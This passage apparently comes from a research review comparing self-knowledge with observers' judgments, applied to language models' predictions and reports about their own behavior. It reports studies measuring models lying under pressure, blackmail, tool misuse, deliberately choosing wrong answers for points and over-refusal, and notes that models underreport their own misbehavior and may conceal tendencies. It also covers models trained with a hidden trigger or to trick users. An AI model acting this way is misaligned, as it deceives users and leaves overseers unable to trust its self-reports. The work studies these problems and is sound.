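| Answers to more than 500 questions | .748 | .197 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| None | .734 | .080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | .629 | .001 |

The twins were not significantly more accurate than the demographic simulations. Their correlation was higher, but at .20 it accounted for only 4 percent of the variation between people. Noise in people's answers can't explain most of the shortfall, because a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of .71 if the outcomes had a reliability of only .5.

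Much of what the twins did reproduce seems to have come from demographic averages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by .132 from those of the demographic simulations and by .252 from those of the real people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is for a researcher who wants to replace a real sample with a simulated one. But less variation can make predictions of individuals more accurate. By Cronbach's formula, a judge whose guesses correlate .20 with the truth makes the smallest errors when the standard deviation of the guesses is a fifth that of the true scores.

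Park and colleagues' later simulations had better results, probably in part because their survey questions were closer to what the interviews covered. A better language model may also have helped, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had an average correlation above .232. Neither team asked friends or spouses to answer for the participants, so it is unclear whether a friend would do better than a correlation of .20.

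People who know someone can recognize errors in a simulation of that person that a stranger would miss. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to simulate the volunteer's replies. Seven acquaintances, and five strangers who had only a basic profile, ranked real and simulated replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The acquaintances most often ranked the real replies first, while the strangers preferred some of the simulated ones. The study covered only one person and used a small, older model, so a current model might be more convincing to acquaintances.

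### Rating traits from what people write and say

Language models can also rate someone's traits from text without any training on that task, which researchers call zero-shot rating. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts, and the ratings correlated .29 on average with self-reports. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports similar results for two later models, with correlations from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness, even after a correction for noise in the self-reports.

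Some of these predictions may contain little information about the individual. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models complete a 60-item questionnaire as particular Facebook users would. Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently make their answers more accurate. The models did best with people who scored near the middle on a trait, and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. In a study of 555 interviews, Zhu (2025) found that models gave much the same ratings when asked again, but that the ratings correlated at most .27 with self-reports.

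Algorithms do better when people talk about their own days or thoughts. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used seven commercial models to rate people from video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The models' ratings agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, informants' ratings typically do.

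The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. But it includes the caveat that the study, of about 160 people, did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison used figures from other studies, and accuracy was again measured against self-reports.

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) applied the method to psychological problems. For about two weeks, 108 people spent a minute each day describing the day's most significant event. Six models rated the transcripts. The mean of their ratings correlated .42 on average with people's own daily reports of their problems, close to the .43 to .45 the researchers cite for human informants.

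The models probably had far less information than the informants, since each person's diaries totaled about 1,800 words. But the diaries and self-reports came from the same person on the same days, so shared method variance may account for some of the agreement.

### Which of an observer's limits software removes

Software largely removes the problem of detection, the stage at which Nadia's husband failed because he was looking at his phone. A program can process every line of a transcript, and Youyou and colleagues point out that it doesn't give too much weight to one or two examples, as people tend to. But more text helps only if it contains new information. In Park and colleagues' later simulations, randomly removing 80 percent of each interview lowered accuracy on the survey only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. In Di Cursi and colleagues' study, giving the models more of a user's posts did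 not consistently reduce errors.

Software can also reduce the effect of individual raters' tastes, because one program can rate everyone by the same standard. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* describes models trained on human ratings of applicants' essays. The models' scores correlated .60 with admissions officers' ratings, while the officers' ratings correlated .28 with one another. This is probably because a model trained on many officers' ratings learns what those ratings have in common, and one officer's quirks mostly cancel out.

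Raters may share a prejudice, which the model would then apply to every applicant. Language models also have their own biases. Wright and colleagues got the best agreement with self-reports by averaging several models, but averaging does not remove biases that the models share. Peng and colleagues' twins gave more trusting answers about other people than their human counterparts did, and they answered almost perfectly on knowledge questions that people often got wrong.

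Software is still limited by what people reveal. Models that read Facebook posts were least accurate on neuroticism, while those that read private diaries were most accurate on negative emotion, with a correlation of .61. People may seldom post about their worries, but the diary instructions asked them how they had felt. Even Park and colleagues' long interviews contained the answers to only about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four more. For the rest, the model had to rely mostly on how similar people tend to answer.

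A diary or an interview contains only what the target has noticed and chosen to tell. A man who doesn't notice that he interrupts people won't mention it in his diary, so a model that reads only the diary has less evidence of the habit than the friends he interrupts. In Ringwald and colleagues' study, the models' ratings of antagonism, which covers hostile and manipulative behavior, related to other measures differently than people's self-ratings did, so the two may have measured different things.

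## Whether language models predict their own answers better than other models do

A language model can be the target of a judgment as well as the observer. Given some text, the model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and it writes an answer by picking one word after another. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text and can then adjust its behavior by training it on further examples, which is called fine-tuning. A model with privileged access to itself should predict its own answers better than another model can.

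Researchers test this much as they would compare a person's predictions about herself with her friend's predictions about her. In self-prediction, they fine-tune a model on examples of its own answers and ask it how it would answer new questions. In cross-prediction, they fine-tune a second model on the same examples and ask it how the first model would answer.

The design avoids several problems of research on people. The target and the observer model train on the same examples. Researchers record the target's actual answer in a separate conversation, so they need no diaries or coders. They can also swap the two models' roles, so that greater capability alone can't explain a model's advantage in predicting itself. But the design introduces a new problem, because training a model to predict its answers also changes those answers a little, as if filling in a questionnaire changed a person's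 habits.

### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this on models including GPT-4o and Llama 70B. A model asked to predict its whole answer could just answer the question, so they asked about a property of the answer instead. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second letter of its continuation. They also asked whether a number the model gave would be even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply immediately, so they could not write out the answer first and inspect it.

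Each model trained on 30,000 examples and then predicted the same properties on kinds of tasks it had not trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

| Target | Accuracy of the target | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so general ability can't explain the result. More examples would not have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. The target might have learned about itself from other training data that the outside model never saw, but this explanation is unlikely because the models predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

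The self-trained models also learned to predict the probabilities of their different answers, although the training examples included only each model's most likely answer. For example, a model that answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent should predict a 70 percent chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 points after training on itself. A cross-trained model's predictions were off by 21.3 points.

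Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behavior without telling it how. They took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to other questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent. An observer relying on the old answers would have matched those more often. But the test included no outside model, so it shows only that the model's self-predictions changed along with its behavior.

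The advantage appeared only for short answers. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of their own responses, the tone of a movie review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent. Training models to predict their own behavior did not consistently improve their scores on broader tests of self-knowledge.

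Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the letter. This would explain the failures, since a model can't compose a whole movie review internally before it writes the first word. Similarly, a man can predict whether he would laugh at a joke by imagining that he hears it, while his friend has to rely on what the man has laughed at before. This gives the man an advantage even if he has no beliefs about his own sense of humor.

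### The similarity explanation

Llama may predict its own answers better than GPT-4o predicts them simply because GPT-4o is a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that models generally predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. Assumed similarity has the same effect in research on people, as when wives copy their own openness scores in rating their husbands. A fair test of privileged access therefore needs an outside model that is almost identical to the target.

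Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, the researchers measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than to the other, and separately asked the model which was better English. They then checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched other models' probabilities.

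The replies never correlated more than .25 with the model's own probabilities. They correlated about as well with the probabilities of nearly identical models and of other models in the same family, and only about .03 less with those of unrelated models. After the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's replies no longer matched its own probabilities better than another model's. A second experiment, in which models chose the likelier next word, had the same result. The models usually picked the right sentence, so they had understood the question.

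Even a model that did consult its own probabilities could fail this test. Suppose its replies carry information about another model only through the information they carry about itself. Then, as with people who project their self-view onto others, the replies' correlation with the other model's probabilities equals their correlation with the model's own probabilities multiplied by the correlation between the two models' probabilities. If the replies correlate .20 with the model's own probabilities, and those correlate .95 with a near-twin's, the replies will correlate .19 with the twin's, and the control for similarity will account for the whole difference. The comparison with unrelated models is more informative. If their probabilities correlated .50 with the model's, for example, the replies' correlation should fall from .20 to .10. Song and colleagues found a small drop, which suggests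 that the replies drew mostly on knowledge of English that all the models share.

This result doesn't contradict the main finding of *Looking Inward*, because the models there were also poor at predicting themselves before fine-tuning. It shows that models don't automatically use privileged information when asked about grammar, but not that they can't learn to. The similarity objection still applies to *Looking Inward*, which did not control for it.

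Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without fine-tuning. Models predicted, for instance, a particular word of their coming answer, or which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it at length. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). The researchers chose tasks on which models answer differently, so that a model could not succeed by giving the obvious answer. But models that answer differently are also poor stand-ins for one another, so similarity alone could produce the advantage.

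### Explaining one's own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, moved the comparison from a model's answers to its internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and certain patterns in them respond to certain subjects, such as city names. The researchers trained several models to describe what a given pattern in one target, Llama-3.1-8B, responds to, giving each model the pattern itself as input. A separate model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 against reference descriptions. The researchers also had the trained models describe whole activations, which the training had not covered, and tested how well those descriptions predicted what the activations would respond to.

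| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions | Correlation for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | .50 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | .49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a variant tuned to follow instructions) | 77.1 | .47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a much larger relative) | 74.1 | .34 |
| Qwen3-8B (another developer's model) | 70.3 | .21 |

The larger relative and the unrelated model, Qwen, explained the target less well than it explained itself, but its predecessor did just as well. The similarity explanation predicts this, and Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more they resembled the target. The larger relative and Qwen also needed an extra step to convert the target's activations into their own format. When the researchers improved that conversion for the larger relative, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1.

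So the target's advantage came from interpreting its own activations better than the outsiders, which could also see them. This is still a practical reason to train a model to explain itself. Li and colleagues also reported that models had an advantage in predicting how their own answers would change if some of their activations were replaced or if part of the question, such as a hint, was removed.

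A model's behavior shifts as it trains on such explanations, so it could learn to describe either its original behavior or its current behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this by regenerating the training labels at every step so that a chosen share of them agreed with the model's current behavior. When about 70 percent or more of the labels agreed, the explanations fitted the model's current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60 percent or less, they fitted neither. A model can therefore learn to keep up with its own changes from somewhat inaccurate labels. This comparison is between a model and its earlier self, so it doesn't show whether another model could keep up equally well.

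### Explanations that help others predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its next answers. A model might read a description of a patient, judge whether he has heart disease and explain why. A predictor model then guesses what it would answer about a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the gain is

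(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors. Raising accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, for example, would remove a third of the errors.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The target's own explanations were more useful in all five families of models, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, though explanations from the other models still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Many of the models reason privately before answering, and their explanations may draw on that reasoning. But the advantage also appeared, at 1.7 points, in the one family that doesn't reason privately.

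These outsiders had much less evidence than the cross-trained models in *Looking Inward*. They had learned nothing about the target and were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the target's. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, gave each observer all of a participant's choices in their study of how people choose homes. If a model consistently treats age as important in heart disease, age will affect both its answers and its explanations, so the explanations will be useful without any privileged access. An outsider trained on the target's answers might learn to treat age the same way.

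A model's explanation can also mislead. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

### When the outsider does as well

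Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave the observing model the same training as the target model and found that the target predicted its own behavior no better than the observer did. They had an AI system search ordinary conversations for odd behavior and edit the prompts to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30. The researchers turned each such edit into a yes-or-no question about whether it would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points.

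The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 24,000 such questions about themselves and the same number about each other. On new questions about either model, the other model was as accurate as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and read only the conversation, did at least about as well as any of the trained models. Much of what determines an edit's effect is apparently visible in the text.

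Li and colleagues had found a self-advantage in predicting the effect of removing a hint, using the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, private information may help only after both models have learned how the target generally behaves, which takes longer for varied conversations than for hints. If so, 24,000 examples may have been too few, so the result doesn't rule out privileged access in general. Both targets were also small models.

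Later papers describe *Looking Inward* in ways that can seem contradictory. Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no privileged access. Their claim covers only hints, and it fits the paper's result on "Are you sure?" but not its main result. Mayne and colleagues cite the main result and say they follow its approach, although the other models in their study had no training on the target model. Song and colleagues correctly report that it found a self-prediction advantage after fine-tuning, but object that similarity could explain it.

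### Modeling oneself and inspecting one's states

Predicting one's own answers does not require looking at one's own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

- The model's description of its internal state must be accurate.
- The description must depend on that state, so that it would change if the state did.
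- The influence must be internal, and not pass through text that the model has already written.
- The model must register the state as its own state before describing it.

A model that correctly describes itself as a language model because its developers trained it to do so fails the second condition. It has a model of itself, like a man whose doctor has told him he has high blood pressure. A model that reads its own strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it fails the third. Lindsey admits he has only indirect evidence on the fourth.

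Research on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, illustrates the third condition. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count it as a lightweight kind of introspection if a model correctly infers its temperature from a sentence it has just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that a person who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever hasn't introspected either. On its stricter definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

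To test whether language models can judge their own temperature setting, Song and three colleagues had four models write factual or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or a video-game creature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, but none did better than chance, so the experiment shows that the models had no usable information about the setting, not that an outsider knew as much as they did.

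Lindsey instead changed the internal state directly. He recorded the activations that text in capital letters produced in Claude Opus 4.1, subtracted those that ordinary text produced, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. It replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the change. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. An outsider reading the conversation could not have detected the change, so only the model had this information. But detecting an artificial change would not necessarily help a model predict its own answers.

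Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this design requires privileged access but doubt that the model recognizes the injection, since it may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject, while its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the manipulated prompts from the injections. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, which might have done better.

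Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which researchers labeled sentences according to a model's own activations and the model learned to predict the labels for new sentences. Simple classifiers given only the words, before the model had processed them, were as accurate as the models. Similarly, someone who knows that a woman is watching a horror film could guess that her pulse has risen without measuring it. When the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. Nisbett and Wilson asked for the same control in 1977, when they required people to explain themselves better than an observer could. Singh and colleagues did not apply this control to the experiments in *Looking Inward*. They accept that the paper shows privileged access, but attribute it to self-simulation, which doesn't require a model to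 represent its own states.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a test of ordinary self-knowledge. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Opus 4.1 had written it, and asked whether it had meant to. It answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations just before the word, it answered that it had meant to write the word. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the answer depended partly on the model's earlier internal state. The injection also made the model claim a word it had not chosen, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defended a face they had rejected.

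## Whether language models' descriptions of their behavior are about themselves

The "bread" experiment concerned a single word that the model had apparently just written. Developers and users more often want to know about a model's dispositions, such as how often it lies under pressure or drops a correct answer when a user pushes back. A model can't find that out by simulating one reply, because a disposition is a pattern over many occasions. It needs to know something about how it usually behaves, as a woman does when a researcher asks how often she argues.

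Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested models for such knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured twelve models from six labs, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, once with reasoning before the answer and once without. Seven of their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to pushback, factual knowledge, choosing answers the model believes are wrong to earn points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two used conversations in which the model worked as an airline's customer service agent, and measured how often it broke the airline's policy and how often it passed the customer to a human.

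Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate for each is the share of initially correct answers the model abandons when the user insists on a different one. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar correlate the predictions with the measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. Like the correlation between Tom's and Mary's ratings, this one is calculated within a single target, so it measures how well a model predicts where it gives in most, but not how well it predicts whether it gives in more than other models do.

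| Who answered, and about whom | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | .04 | .24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
| The other models, each about itself, averaged | .10 | .35 |

Models predicted their own behavior slightly better when asked about AI agents in general than when asked about themselves, although with the exact items the difference (.24 against .28) was well within the margin of error. The other models' .35 benefits from averaging, as an average of several friends' ratings does. Individual models' predictions matched their own behavior hardly better than they matched other models' behavior.

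The best predictor, which involved no questions, was the average measured behavior of the other models. It correlated .53 with the target's behavior. Cronbach would have called this stereotype accuracy, since it comes from knowing which situations lead models in general to misbehave.

### How much there was to know

A correlation of .24 could be low because the model has little information about its own behavior, because the measured rates are noisy, or because the model differs little from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much the noise and the similarity between models matter.

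The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, given the noise in the measured rates. The knowledge evaluation had 20 questions per subject, and a model that would get 80 percent of all such questions right could easily score 70 or 90 percent on 20 of them. To estimate the ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements from each rate and its number of samples, then took the square root of their reliability. They dropped cases with a reliability below .5. When models were shown the exact items, their predictions about themselves reached a median of 27 percent of the ceiling, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

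To estimate how much of a behavior is specific to one model, they used

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is .60 and c is .90, the model-specific share is 1 − (.60/.90)², or about .56. The estimate was only about .04 for knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, and .10 for choosing wrong answers for points. It was .62 for misusing tools, .76 for demographic bias and about .97 for breaking the airline's policy. These are upper limits on what self-knowledge could add, since a model might differ from others in ways that it could never report.

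Self-knowledge should therefore show most clearly in the airline evaluations. Models predicted better there when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general (.11 against −.09 for breaking policy, and .22 against .02 for passing customers on). But each evaluation had only seven conditions in the final test, and other models' answers about themselves predicted about as well (.24 and .21). Models had also seen only the start of each conversation, so they had to predict how a long exchange would go as well as what they would do in it.

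Blandfort and Pawar also tested incremental validity, or how much a model's predictions of its own behavior add to what the other models' average behavior already predicts. With the exact items, the average partial correlation was .12, which is small but clearly above zero. Part of that could come from reading the items well, which any capable observer could do. Larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the interval was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

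### Answers that flatter the speaker

Models predicted different rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. Where a high rate is desirable, as with factual knowledge, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves.

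The students asked about buying a daffodil also expected better of themselves than of their peers. Asking about others usually gave a less biased forecast for both students and models, though not always for models. When given only a description of a task in which they could earn points by choosing wrong answers, models underestimated how often they would do so by an average of 2 percentage points, while their answers about AI agents in general overestimated the models' own rate by 31.

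Epley and Dunning found that people's self-predictions were too generous but still better than peers' predictions at telling who would act. Models' first-person answers were also biased, but averaged over the nine evaluations, they were no better at ranking than answers about AI agents in general. One reason is that models often answered "would you" questions with a statement of policy instead of an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of first-person predictions were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the question changed. Every model in the main study predicted zero tool misuse under pressure in every condition. This pattern fits Koehler and Poon's account of people who forecast from their intentions, except that people usually make at least a small allowance for circumstances.

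A model might also know its tendencies and hide them. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to make admission easier, including a survey method in which the model reports how many acts on a list it would commit, but not which ones. The survey method uncovered nothing, and the other methods that worked did so only for individual models. These results make concealment a less likely explanation, though Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

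### An outsider with the same record

People may know their habits because they remember what they have done. A model usually has no memory of its earlier conversations. In place of that memory, Blandfort and Pawar gave each model its own measured rates on some conditions and asked it to predict the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was .19, compared with .28 when an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made the predictions from the same record.

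The analyst may just have been better at reading records. To check, the researchers had each of six models read all six models' records on five evaluations. Predictions averaged .24 when a model read its own record and .25 when it read another's, so having produced the behavior gave a model no advantage in interpreting it.

Morris and colleagues found the opposite in people. Observers who saw every choice a participant had made between homes were still less accurate than the participant about how that participant weighed the options. But the participants had made those choices minutes earlier and could remember making them, whereas the model's record was as new to it as to the analyst.

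### Training a model on its own behavior

Training can give a model knowledge of its own behavior, but it also changes the behavior that the model learns to predict. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own tendency to answer "yes". They measured this tendency as how much more often a model affirms a behavior when doing so means saying "yes" rather than "no". The table gives correlations for 40 question categories left out of training.

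| Model | Before training, with its own behavior | After training, with its new behavior | After training, with its old behavior | Average change in the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | 12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | 4 points |

All four models improved. Training changed their behavior because a model's habits and its descriptions of them depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Afterward, Qwen described its earlier behavior more accurately than its current behavior, while Llama, whose behavior changed most, described its current behavior more accurately. People who predict that they will do something become somewhat more likely to do it, which makes the prediction more accurate. Training a model on a record of its behavior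 does not inherently move the behavior toward the description, so researchers have to measure the behavior again afterward.

The new knowledge was also narrow. Training on single answers, the method of *Looking Inward*, raised Llama's accuracy on that task from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but its self-reports of dispositions barely changed (.18 before, .19 after). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize, but did not test, that training can teach a model to report some property of a single answer because the model computes that answer while responding to the prompt. They suggest that nothing in that computation represents how often the model would give in across a thousand prompts.

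### Dispositions that researchers trained in

Betley and colleagues reached a more favorable result in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that always chose the risky option or always chose the safe one, without labeling which was risky. When later asked how they approach lotteries, models trained on the risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples never described them that way.

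Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with a very small adjustment to a single layer of each model. The risk-trained model described its disposition correctly in all of its answers, and a model trained to write insecure code did so in 85 percent. Models trained to trick a user into saying a secret word were correct less often, in 56 to 66 percent of answers.

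Lindsey reads Betley and colleagues' result as requiring privileged access. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, give a simpler account. They found that fine-tuning the model to make risky choices amounts to adding nearly the same fixed pattern to its activations whatever the prompt, and that adding such a pattern without fine-tuning also made the model describe itself as risky. If the pattern pushes the model toward the general idea of risk, it can change both the choices and the self-description without either depending on the other. Asking the model about other AI systems would help to test this, because a model that merely leans toward the word "risky" should apply it to them too.

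A model's self-description can also change separately from its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added patterns to the activations of four small open models, then had the models play two risk games and fill in two questionnaires. Patterns taken from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases but did not change how the models played in any of them. Patterns taken from a model's own choices changed how it played in all 16 cases but had weak and inconsistent effects on its questionnaire answers.

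This result may differ from that of Wang and colleagues, who got both effects from one pattern, because the two teams obtained their patterns differently. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on risky choices in many invented scenarios. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, a pattern taken from one game kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other, so it probably captured something like "turn over more cards" rather than a general tendency to take risks.

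The trained dispositions were also much simpler than the ones in *Strangers to Themselves*. A model that always takes the risky option has only one fact to report, while a model that lies only in some situations must also identify those situations. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a hidden trigger was present, it learned the behavior but reported the trigger poorly.

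### Reporting how much each attribute counts

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for more detail than a single word. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. They gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and trained the models on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights.

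The models then made new choices, from which the researchers estimated how much weight they gave each attribute. In separate conversations, the models reported those weights themselves. The reported and estimated weights correlated .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, when the models could only guess what Macbeth might want, the correlations were .10 and −.01. After further training on examples of correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75. Correlations also rose for new characters whose preferences had not been trained in, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

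Plunkett and colleagues compare these figures with the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. But the human figure is an average across each person's nine attributes, and the models' figures pool 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice. More importantly, Morris and colleagues checked whether observers who saw the same choices could do as well, which Plunkett and colleagues did not do. The models before fine-tuning had not seen the choices, so they are closer to Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who had only a general description.

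The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the models to report the weights without introspection. Singh and colleagues describe the same possibility as stored self-knowledge, like that of a woman who has known for years that she hates small homes. The design makes this hard to rule out because the weights belonged to characters. Someone who watched Macbeth choose 50 condos could say that he likes low ceilings, and the models may have learned about Macbeth in much the same way. Training a second model on the same 50 choices and asking it to report the first model's weights would test whether the first has information about itself that the choices don't provide.

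### Other models as informants

Researchers have also used informant reports with language models. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with a Big Five profile in its instructions. GPT-4o also played 15 observers for each character, as its friends, relatives and colleagues. Each observer held five conversations with the character and then rated its personality. The character rated itself, and human raters judged a small sample from the conversations. The table gives the rank correlations of the self-ratings and observer ratings with the human judgments.

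| Trait | Character's self-rating | Average of observers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .22 | .42 |

The self-ratings correlated between .93 and .97 with the profiles in the instructions, so the characters were mostly repeating their instructions. They did not always talk as instructed, though. For example, Ethan was set to the lowest possible agreeableness and rated himself 1.7 on a five-point scale, but he talked apologetically and helpfully, and observers rated him 3.0 on average. Across all characters, observers rated agreeableness 1.07 standard deviations higher than the characters did. Kim and colleagues found almost no such gap in people.

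The match with the assigned profiles improved as observers were added, then leveled off at about five to seven. This is close to the five friends or relatives that Connelly and Ones needed for a reliable rating of extraversion, but the reasons differ. Human friends have partly separate biases, which averaging removes. Fifteen copies of GPT-4o in different roles share most of their biases, so their average can settle early on a shared mistake. For openness, the match leveled off at only about .60. The self-reports also came from GPT-4o playing an assigned role, so they show that it can report the profile it was given, but not whether it knows anything about itself.

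### Ranking models as psychologists rank people

Most research on people tests whether judgments rank them in the right order. Contreras (2026) tested this for models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier questionnaires for models measured human traits, which might not suit them, so Contreras wrote 300 items about behavior typical of AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested warnings. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

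Models answered consistently, but their self-ratings correlated only .09 on average with the human ratings. Even with the noise in the human ratings, the correlations could have reached .55 to .78. The self-ratings of Vazire and Mehl's students correlated .26 with recordings of their behavior, which is above the upper end of Contreras's interval (.18), but the criteria differ too much for a close comparison.

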